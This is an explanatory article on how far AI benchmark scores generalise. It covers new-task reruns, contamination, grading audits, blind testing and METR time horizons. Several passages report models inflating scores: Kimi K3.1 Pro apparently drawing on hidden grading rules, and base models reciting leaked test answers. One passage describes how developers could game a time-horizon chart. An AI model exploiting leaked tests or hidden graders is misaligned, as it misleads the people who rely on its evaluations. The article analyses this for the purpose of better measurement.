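Scoring rules and hosting can also change a result. Epoch AI ran GLM-4.6, an open-weight model, on GPQA-Diamond through 15 companies that host it. By The Decoder's reading of the results chart, the scores ranged from around 80% to below 40%. They varied partly because Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, which it does not normally do. Retrying those requests would have produced higher scores.

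### From test problems to paid work

The software company sampled last year's requests, but it wants to know about next year's. Its 80% could be wrong because the 300 sampled requests happened to be unrepresentative of the log, which the ±4.5 points allow for, or because next year's requests will be different. A larger sample from the log would not reduce the second error, and no standard error includes it. Using a sample of one population to draw conclusions about another is extrapolation, and it needs evidence beyond the sample.

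The step from tested to untested tasks may be small for a support desk with a stable product. It is much larger when somebody uses scores on test problems to predict how a model will do at paid work. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that benchmark tasks tend to be well defined, self-contained and easy to check. Tasks at work depend on other tasks and other people, the goal may change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. Scores on a benchmark without such tasks don't show how much these difficulties lower a model's success rate.

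A score on one dataset may not extend even to another dataset built for the same task. *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* points to performance gaps between such datasets and argues that the field has paid too little attention to how well a dataset represents its task.

A benchmark score can put limits on a model's success rate for a whole job, even when part of the job was not tested. Suppose that 70% of a job consists of tasks like those in a benchmark, where the model succeeds 80% of the time, and nothing is known about the rest. The model's success rate for the whole job must be between 56% and 86%. That 30-point range stays the same whether the benchmark has 100 tasks or 100,000. Narrowing it requires learning something about the other 30% of the job, for instance by trying the model on a sample of it.

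A researcher could also compare benchmark scores with results at work in many occupations and measure how much the two usually differ. The occupation would then be the sampling unit, and this would give some basis for an interval for an untested occupation, though two or three occupations would be far too few.

### Is an interval for an imagined population worth having?

Most benchmarks have no record like the company's log to sample tasks from. Their intervals for new tasks refer instead to Miller's hypothetical super-population, which nobody has listed or sampled from.

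One objection is that such an interval means nothing, because the standard error doesn't measure anything if there was no sampling and nobody can say what repeating it would involve. Psychologists raised a version of this objection against Clark, since experimenters seldom choose the words they test at random. *Benchmarking Culture*, a machine-learning researcher's summary of a conference talk, argues more broadly that no formal proof can show that a program will work on new examples, which is a form of David Hume's problem of induction. It says that researchers persuade one another with demonstrations on shared data, and that they like to rely on "the artifice of clean statistical facts".

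Others defend the interval as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty. Even if the tasks were a perfect random sample, the score would be uncertain by this much, and the defects of real benchmarks mostly add to the uncertainty. Ball and colleagues take this view of the usual margin of error. Zhou and colleagues similarly call their LeetCode sample an idealisation but still report intervals for new problems.

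The defence is usually sound, but the interval is not always a minimum, because it is sometimes too wide. Benchmark writers sometimes choose a fixed number of tasks at each level of difficulty. New sets built the same way would have the same mix of difficulty, so scores would vary less between sets than the formula assumes. If the difficulty levels account for half of the between-task variance in the earlier 100-task example, the ordinary one-run interval is about 22% too wide. The interval is also too wide if the list contains most of the population of tasks, as with a driving theory test that publishes its questions.

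When the margin of error shows only the minimum uncertainty, it can weaken a claim more easily than support one. If a model leads by three points and the margin is five, the lead is not good evidence of greater ability on new tasks, even if we generously assume random sampling. If the lead is eight points, chance in the sampling of tasks is an unlikely explanation, but the lead may still come from how the tasks were filtered or from a scaffold that suits the model.

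### Rankings and levels

In his 2026 book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks are scientifically useful mainly for ranking models, rather than for measuring any one model. According to an essay of the same name on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accuracy figures do not carry over from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar, but rankings often do. One example is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that resembles ImageNet only in size. When researchers trained the main image-recognition designs of the 2010s on ImageNot from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

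Generalizability theory uses separate error formulas for the level of a score and for a ranking. If a new set of tasks is ten points harder for every model, every original score is ten points too high for the new tasks, but the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change only if the new tasks affect some models' scores more than others.

With language models such differences are common. Hardt says that the stability of the ImageNet years does not extend to today's broad language benchmarks. Developers train on different, undisclosed data, so one model may have been trained more on the kind of task in the test. He suggests training every model on the same practice material before testing. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) says Hardt believes that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed. In benchmarks that combine many kinds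 of task, adding some weak models to the comparison can also change the order of the best ones. Romanou and colleagues found that a single alteration to the prompts changed the ranking of models in 63% of cases, although some of those changes may be swaps between models with nearly equal scores.

A ranking also doesn't show whether a model is good enough. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo compares a score used for ranking to a compass, which only has to point in the right direction, and a score used to judge whether a model is good enough to a certificate, which has to justify trust in a level of performance. A research team that misreads a ranking may waste a training run. A company that doubts a certifying score can try the model on a small part of its own work before relying on it. Regulators often can't, Koyejo notes, and they also have to expect developers to train their models to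 pass whatever test the rules name.

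## What happened when models were given newly written tasks?

The most direct way to test a claim about how models perform on new tasks is to collect new tasks in the same way as the old ones and run the same models on both. Researchers have done this several times, and many models scored lower on the new tasks.

A model can score lower on new tasks for several reasons. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) lists two main sources of inflated scores on old tasks. One is contamination, where the model saw test tasks or their answers in training. The other is too much training on the kind of task in the test. A third possibility is that the old score was sound and the new tasks are harder.

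### ImageNet and CIFAR-10 rebuilt

In the 2010s, researchers measured progress in image recognition on two public test sets, ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes). Each image is one task. Researchers tuned models on the same images for almost ten years, and many people suspected that this had inflated the scores.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They drew the images from the original sources, Tiny Images for CIFAR-10 and the photo site Flickr for ImageNet, and chose Flickr photos from about the same years as the originals. Two of the researchers did the job that student labellers had done for the original CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, online workers picked the photos that matched each class, with some original ImageNet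 photos mixed in as a check. On average, the workers picked the original photos 71% of the time and the new ones 73%.

Every model scored lower on the new images, but the ranking hardly changed:

| Test set | Model | Old score | New score | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
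| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts:

old score − new score = effect of reusing the old test + difference between the two task populations + chance

Chance is too small a factor to matter here, because the 95% margin of error with 10,000 images is at most ±1 point. The newest models dropped less than older ones, even though researchers had spent more years tuning them on the same test. They should have dropped most if reuse of the test were the main cause. Each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 set went with 1.7 extra points on the new one, and each extra point on the old ImageNet set went with 1.1. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute most of the drop to harder images.

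Percentage-point drops slightly understate how much the newest models were affected, because the same increase in difficulty takes fewer points off a score of 98% than off a score of 86%. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which image difficulty follows a bell curve and each classifier has a level of skill. In that model, scores on the old and new tests are related by a straight line when both are put on the probit scale, where 50% is 0 and 84% is about 1. On that scale, the scores of the three CIFAR-10 models in the table fall by 0.45 to 0.47 and those of the three ImageNet models by 0.31 to 0.36. The newest models were therefore about as badly affected as the oldest, which still counts against reuse as the main cause.

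A further experiment showed that a test can easily become harder. The researchers made three versions of the ImageNet test from the same Flickr photos, changing only how often workers had to pick a photo for it to be included.

| Version | How often workers picked the photos | Average change from the old score |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Picked by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
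| The most-picked photos | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three versions contained correctly labelled photos, but the average score varied by 14 points between them. The description "photos collected in the same way as ImageNet" is therefore too loose to determine a score even to the nearest ten points.

The experiment could not rule out every effect of reusing the tests. If tuning had inflated all the scores by the same amount, the ranking would have stayed the same and the newest models would have shown no extra drop. Detecting this uniform inflation would have required the makers of each original test to split their images at random and keep one half hidden for several years. Recht and colleagues knew of no such hidden half for either test.

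### Why reusing a test did less harm than expected

In theory, reusing the same tasks can inflate scores a lot. Suppose a team tests 100 versions of a model, all with a true success rate of 75%, and reports the best score. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best score will be about 76% on a test with 10,000 tasks and about 86% on a test with 100.

The damage can be worse if people use earlier scores to decide what to try next. For example, someone could submit 1,000 random answer sheets for a true-or-false test of 1,000 questions, reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, and then take a majority vote on each question. The combined sheet would score about 79% on the test but 50% on new questions.

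Recht and colleagues offer two explanations for why nothing like this happened with images. One is that researchers may, without meaning to, build only on methods that clearly improve on the best result. The Ladder, a method Blum and Hardt devised for running competitions, uses a similar rule. It gives entrants a new score only when they clearly beat their previous best, so they learn very little from small differences due to luck. The other is that researchers were choosing among rather similar models. The CIFAR-10 networks shared many errors, which made it less likely that one would beat the others by luck. The experiments don't support one explanation over the other.

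Hardt has called benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine. Recht and colleagues wanted to see whether other fields had been as fortunate, and suggested checking language tasks and competition sites such as Kaggle next.

### GSM1k, a new set of school maths problems

GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By mid-2024 the top models scored over 95% on it. Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote a counterpart, GSM1k, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024).

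The writers saw three GSM8k problems as examples and wrote new ones with a set number of steps, without using AI. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team threw out any problem where the two answers differed. The team also removed problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k. This left 1,205 of the 2,108 problems.

Zhang and colleagues checked the likeness of the two sets in three ways:

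- Nineteen people tried to spot the one new problem among four old ones. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new set may be slightly easier.
- Two language models trained only on data from before 2021 scored about the same on both sets. This check is weak if, as one would expect of such old models, both scores were close to zero.

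The largest drops on GSM1k were about 8 points. Scores fell for nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families, but fell little or not at all for the GPT, Claude and Gemini models. For a model that scores about 80%, the difference between two sets of this size has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±3 points. A small drop in one model could therefore be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain drops across a whole family.

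Unlike in the ImageNet result, where every model's score fell, some models here were unaffected. If the new problems were simply harder, those models' scores should have fallen too. Uneven drops also change how models rank against each other. Zhang and colleagues found that several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did much worse on the new problems.

A model can still be useful if its score drops on new problems. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on them but still solved more than half, about as many as a model more than 25 times its size.

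Memorization of the test explains only part of the drop in scores on new problems. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8k, as a sign of whether it had been trained on the problems. Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but did not assign the text an especially high probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that graded steps of reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this grading leaked correct reasoning for GSM8k into its training. The Llemma models' scores hardly dropped, even though their public training data contained a few GSM8k problems.

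Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop. It seems unlikely that the company kept the test out of the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to do the arithmetic, even if it has also seen the problems.

A weak model can gain much more from exposure to test questions. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes an extreme case in which researchers deliberately trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on public test sets. The paper reports that the model scored well on leaderboards but showed no meaningful ability on other tasks.

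### Using dates to separate memory from difficulty

Several coding benchmarks test models only on problems published after the models' training ended, so the models can't have memorised them. *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code* (2026) lists LiveCodeBench, LiveBench and SWE-Bench-Live among these. Models that pass over 90% of HumanEval, an older set of short programming exercises, do much worse on these newer benchmarks. That difference alone doesn't show how much memorisation raised the HumanEval scores, because the newer benchmarks also contain different and often harder tasks.

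*AlgoBench* (2026) has a better design. It sorts programming problems by year and also tests models on newly built variants of each problem. The results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, were as follows (the variant scores come from subtracting the reported gaps).

| | Problems from 2020 | Problems from 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 82.4% | 63.8% | −18.6 points |
| New variants | 44.2% | 40.7% | −3.5 points |
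| Gap | 38.2 points | 23.1 points | −15.1 points |

Fifteen points of the drop seem to reflect the benefit of having seen older problems in training. If the 2024 problems were just harder, the score on their variants should have fallen about as much as the score on the originals, but it fell by only 3.5 points.

*AlgoBench* presents the whole gap as a measure of how much memory can add to a score, which probably overestimates the effect. A gap of 23 points remains on the 2024 problems, and if GPT-4o had never seen those, the variants must be harder than the originals for some other reason.

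Tests for memorisation also find differences by date. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) looked at benchmarks with a new edition every year. For six models, the typical sign of memorisation was 5 to 15 points stronger for editions that could have been in the training data than for later ones. The test measures familiarity and doesn't show the effect on accuracy.

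A recent problem may not be new to a model, because it can be an old exercise with a new title. Zhou and colleagues chose the newest LeetCode problems for their repeated-run experiment, but they note that this only limits contamination, and they did not test for it.

Evaluators can also run models on mathematics competition problems on the day they are released. But a single contest has few problems, so its score is an imprecise estimate of how a model would do on other new problems. With 15 problems and a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±25 percentage points. Evaluators can combine several contests, but then they have to account for differences in difficulty.

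### Modified tasks and recited answers in 2026

Some of the most recent evidence comes from a rerun of MaxxBench in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a preprint from November 2026. For MaxxBench, Lo and Lo had changed the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and updated the reference solutions and tests to match. A change could be as small as asking for file names in lower case.

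| Model | Original tasks | Modified tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

Both models scored lower on the new tasks, and their ranking did not change. Chance is unlikely to explain the drops. Even if the two sets of 89 tasks were unrelated and each model had tried every task only once, the 95% margin of error for the difference between a model's two scores would be 12 or 13 points. The actual margin is narrower because the tasks were matched and the runs were repeated.

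The preprint suggests that the drops may be a sign of models being overfitted to familiar benchmarks, but we would also expect similar drops in both models if the changes made the tasks harder. Testing a model that had finished training before DeepSWE existed would help to distinguish between these explanations, because any drop in its score could not come from familiarity with the original tasks.

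More specific evidence comes from Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work and grades it with hidden programs. Schaeffer and Räuker had found that Kimi K3.1 Pro's reasoning sometimes contained grading rules that were not in its instructions. In the preprint's own check, an AI judge found apparent cases of this on 9 of 63 tasks, and on 1 of 63 for the previous model, Kimi K3. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When the researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, the list included the four vocal ranges that the hidden program checked.

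A model might guess some of these rules from general knowledge, since music textbooks give ordinary vocal ranges. But Schaeffer and Räuker also found that when they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, the model kept following the old rule, which is harder to explain as guesswork.

The researchers also tested four base models, which have been trained on a large body of text but not as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. The researchers counted a task as leaked only if the question, any options and the reference answer all matched, apart from spacing and capital letters. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced a spelling mistake from HumanEval.

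| Base model | HumanEval tasks leaked | Average on 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked tasks marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last when leaked tasks are marked wrong. This is good evidence that its training data contained test questions. But its adjusted score of 68.6 is not an estimate of how it would score on new questions, because the adjustment also removes credit for questions it could have answered without the leak.

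In the published figures, ERNIE scored about 92% on the leaked GSM8k problems and 86% on the rest. On OpenBookQA, a science quiz, 85% of the questions had leaked, and ERNIE got about 97% of the others right. Those others may have been in the training data too, since a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. Only newly written questions could show how well ERNIE would score on questions it had not seen.

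### The SWE-bench Verified audit

Even a benchmark claim depends on correct grading, and OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified found that the grading was often wrong.

OpenAI helped create the 500-task set by having people screen an older collection. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the set and published an audit. The audit covered 138 tasks that models often failed. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, at least 59.4% of those tasks had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

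This comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The share is probably lower among the other 362 tasks, because the auditors chose the 138 for their high failure rate, and broken tests cause failures.

A score of 70% on SWE-bench Verified means that the model's code passed the tests on 70% of tasks. The model may also have solved some of the other 30%, since a test can reject a correct solution. Repeated runs can't reveal this error because the test will reject the same solution every time.

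The audit also found signs of contamination. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that leading models could reproduce details of a solution word for word from the task's identifier alone. Flawed tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but nobody knows the size of either effect well enough to correct for it. The two problems can also combine, because a model that has memorized the original fix may pass a flawed test that rejects a different but equally correct solution. This gives models that have memorized more fixes an advantage on flawed tasks.

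OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation after another audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

### Tests that developers can't see

Keeping the tasks secret is the simplest protection against contamination. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first, although they had to send the questions to the companies whose closed models they tested. They also held back a few extra problems to help them find out whether the rest had leaked.

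Scale AI and the US government's AI testing centre took the same approach with DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that about 30 leading models typically answered half of the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. Scale's head of policy said it was key to use questions the models had never seen.

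A private test gives a cleaner score, but it can't show how inflated the public scores are unless it has a public counterpart. The best design, which Recht and colleagues wished for, is to split one pool of tasks at random, publish one part and hide the other. Both parts are then chosen the same way, so any later gap between their scores must come from exposure, tuning or chance. Detecting a small gap takes a large pool. If a set the size of DualChem were split into halves of 300, a model scoring 67% would have to show a gap of more than about 7.5 points to rule out chance at the usual significance level.

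In July 2026, NIST started the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme to test models on blind data. NIST (2026) describes two ways to take part. Organisations can submit an unpublished dataset and a task, and NIST will test leading models on them. Developers can submit a model, and NIST will run it in a closed environment so that the developer never sees the questions. NIST plans to expand the programme in four phases, from a handful of tests to hundreds, and to publish the results with a measure of uncertainty.

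The first three tests use images, and lower numbers are better on each. So far, NIST's *AITE Test Results* covers only one model, an unnamed example that NIST's *AITE Overview* describes as an open-source model from autumn 2025.

| Test | Trials | Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading charts of quantum dots, tiny devices that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 | 0.24 to 0.30 |
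| Checking whether software has identified genetic variants correctly | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.561 | 0.549 to 0.572 |
| Spotting public-safety events in video frames | 3,000 | Detection cost | 0.069 | 0.031 to 0.104 |

The genetics result is poor. The measure gives equal weight to the rates of false alarms and misses. If it is their plain average, as its name suggests, tossing a coin would score 0.5, and the model did slightly worse. The results can't yet show whether blind testing changes scores or rankings, because they cover only one model and no public versions of the tests.

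Blind data can also become less useful with repeated use. Each published score gives developers a little information about the hidden tasks, so a developer who submitted many versions of a model could start to tune it to the test, as in the answer-sheet example. NIST could limit this by restricting the number of submissions or replacing the data from time to time.

Keeping the tasks secret doesn't make them representative either. NIST's *FAQs* warn readers not to expect similar results on new data and tasks, and suggest that some generalisation may become possible once the programme has many datasets. The 10,000 genetics trials can support a narrow interval for more trials of the same kind, but for a claim about other scientific work, the sample is NIST's three datasets.

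## What does a time horizon say about a new task of the same length?

A time horizon is a benchmark result expressed as the time tasks take a person. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced the measure in March 2025 and puts GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Saying that GPT-5 has an even chance of completing any new task of that length is a new-task claim, so it depends on which tasks METR used and how much they differ from one another.

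### From runs to a horizon

METR's task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score all of them. The shortest take a person a few seconds, and none takes more than 30 hours.

METR first pays people to do the tasks and times them. They are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks had no usable times, so METR used an expert's estimate for those.

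The AI model then attempts each task, usually six to eight times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the passes and fails:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β(log h − log t)

Here t is the length of the task and p is the predicted chance of success. METR fits h and β for each model. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. To keep large task families from dominating the fit, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family.

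The same two numbers give the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is four hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is one hour. If β is 0.6, it is 24 minutes. METR has too few tasks to fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. One of the original paper's main authors points out in a post for METR that a model can therefore lower its 80% horizon by getting better at tasks it usually fails, because its curve becomes flatter.

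### What the intervals cover

METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap, a method that draws new samples from the existing data. The software picks task families at random with replacement, so some appear twice and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks in each chosen family and the runs of each chosen task, then refits the curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval.

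| What the software redraws | Variation it adds | Claim that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of each task | Different results on the same task | Repeated-run claim |
| Tasks in each family | Different tasks of a familiar kind | New-task claim, limited to these families |
| Families | Different kinds of task | New-task claim, including new families |

A claim about the benchmark result itself doesn't require resampling task families, tasks or runs. METR resamples all three for its published interval, so the interval applies to new tasks, not to a rerun of the same 228. It may be slightly too wide even for new tasks, because resampling families already includes the variation among their tasks and runs, and resampling tasks and runs as well counts some of that variation twice.

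The intervals around time horizon estimates are wide. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The METR author says no one knows whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because models tend to fail the same tasks.

The bootstrap can only resample tasks that METR already has. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, the estimated doubling time for horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them (METR, 2026).

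### Half the tasks, or half the runs?

A model with a 50% success rate at some length might always pass the same half of the tasks, like Steady in the earlier example, or it might pass every task half the time, like Erratic. METR says real models are somewhere in between. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time and gave mixed results on the rest.

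If GPT-5 has never tried a task of this length, a 50% chance of success is a reasonable forecast, provided the task resembles METR's. A single run changes that forecast a lot. If GPT-5 passes the mixed tasks half the time, its chance of passing a particular task on the second run is five in six if it passed the first run and one in six if it failed.

Nguyen and Fithian found the same kind of consistency across the suite. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the model passed every run or failed every run. That figure would have been about 60% if a task's length alone determined a model's chance of success.

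### Two meanings of an 80% horizon

Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so an 80% horizon could mean two things. It could be the length at which the model passes a task of average difficulty in 80% of runs, or the length at which it has an 80% success rate across randomly drawn tasks, including unusually easy and hard ones.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 1 on tasks of average difficulty for their length. Suppose also that, at every length, a third of tasks are average, a third are as easy as average tasks one-eighth as long, and a third are as hard as average tasks eight times as long.

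| Task length | Easy | Average | Hard | Random task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 89% | 50% | 11% | 50% |
| 1 hour | 97% | 80% | 33% | 70% |
| 28 minutes | 99% | 90% | 52% | 80% |

At four hours, easy tasks raise the average success rate by as much as hard ones lower it, so both definitions give 50%. At one hour, the model passes 80% of tasks of average difficulty. Its success rate on easy tasks can be at most 20 points higher than that, but its rate on hard tasks can be up to 80 points lower, so it passes a random one-hour task only 70% of the time. The 80% horizon is therefore one hour for tasks of average difficulty (the first definition) and 28 minutes for random tasks (the second). If the easy and hard tasks differed from average by a factor of 16 instead of eight, the horizon for random tasks would be 17 minutes.

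The gap in METR's data may be larger. A Bayesian reanalysis posted on an online forum in 2026 estimated that the 80% horizon for a task of average difficulty is roughly ten times the 80% horizon for a random task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the estimates were 21 minutes and less than one minute, respectively, while METR had reported about 15 minutes. The reanalysis also estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long.

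That spread can't produce a tenfold gap by itself. If difficulty follows a bell curve, the gap is at most a factor of 4.7^0.84, or about 3.7, which occurs when a model always passes tasks below a certain difficulty and always fails those above it. The rest probably arises because the analysis also let the slope of the success curve vary from task to task.

A statistician who works with METR replied that the random-task definition was the right one and that he had used it in his own Bayesian model. His 80% horizons were about twice METR's, rather than far below them. He suspected that the difference came from tasks whose human times were only estimates, which he had kept separate when he calculated the horizons. If an expert guesses one hour for a task that really takes four, the task will look unusually hard for its length, so errors in the times get counted as differences in difficulty.

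In the reanalysis, the analyst had also described METR's own figure as roughly the horizon for a task of average difficulty. METR staff disagreed because METR fits its curve to every run of every task at a given length, including hard ones, which brings the result closer to the horizon for a randomly chosen task. The analyst accepted the correction. Nguyen and Fithian also define the horizon for a randomly chosen task, as the length at which the success rate, averaged over the task population, equals the chosen percentage. This is the useful definition for someone who has a new task for a model and knows only how long it would take a person.

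### How the choice of tasks affects the estimate

In March 2026, METR published a note by one of its researchers on how much time horizons depend on modelling assumptions. According to the note, the choice of tasks is the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of any choice in the analysis. The effects below are for recent models.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on 50% horizon | Effect on 80% horizon |
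|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of two either way | Not given separately |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Leaving out public tasks | Little for most models, 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 | Lower for most |
| Errors in human times | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0% to 60% | Perhaps 20% higher, but anywhere from 0% to 50% |

METR's intervals include the first of these but make no allowance for a different curve or for errors in the human times.

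The note shows that better results can lower a model's time horizon. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When the researcher changed its results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell to nine hours. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flattened it in the original results. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, and there are no tasks over 30 hours to pull it down.

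A handful of long tasks can affect a time horizon just as much. Without the public tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 was 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference from its horizon with those tasks included came from the five public tasks in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. The note concludes that the difference probably arose because so few tasks had so much influence on the result.

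The human times are rough too. The note estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Many of the tasks with the longest recorded times are probably shorter than recorded, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in human times in METR's calculation, which widened the intervals by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies all task lengths by the same factor also multiplies every model's horizon by that factor but leaves the growth rate unchanged, so the growth rate is more reliable than any one model's horizon.

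Length also predicts difficulty better in some ranges than in others. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of length with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. The curve was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so knowing that a new task takes a person 20 minutes rather than three does little to help predict whether a model will pass it. By the same reasoning, a rise in horizon from three minutes to 30 is a much smaller improvement than one from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold.

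### When models reach the end of the suite

The last model METR added to the Time Horizon 1.1 chart was Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026. Its 95% interval reportedly ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper end is almost twice the length of the longest task, so it depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Only five of the 228 tasks reportedly take 16 hours or longer, and METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Running those five tasks more times would not make those measurements much more reliable.

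Measuring a time horizon at a higher reliability level takes many more tasks at every length. The METR author estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. Even if a model passed all 300, the usual upper limit on its failure rate would be about 1%. The share of tasks with faulty grading would also have to be below 1%. If it were 2%, a model that did everything right would appear stuck at 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

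### The critics and METR's replies

The small number of tasks was already a problem before models outgrew the longest ones. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR's original suite had only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours but none at tasks of two to four hours, and its horizon was 59 minutes. Only six tasks took two to four hours, and most were cybersecurity contests. The post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training on such material for safety reasons, in which case the failures had little to do with length.

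METR had also published descriptions of the tasks' topics, so a developer could buy training data on those topics to lengthen its model's time horizon. A developer could also lengthen the horizon by accident, since companies already train heavily on coding and cybersecurity.

The post's third objection is that the logistic curve makes exponential growth almost inevitable. A METR employee replied by fitting a different kind of curve to each model's results, and the trend was still exponential. The employee attributed the trend to the lengths of METR's tasks, which are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and to models' raw scores on them, which have improved at a roughly steady rate. The objection about the number and choice of tasks stands. One of the original paper's authors agreed that it was among the main reasons people read too much into horizons, and METR has since enlarged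 the suite.

Other critics doubt whether tasks with clean automatic scoring can represent real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of internal research tasks of two to four hours and 35% of those of four to eight hours. The type of work mattered at least as much as these differences in length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

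Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to estimate an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for work at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

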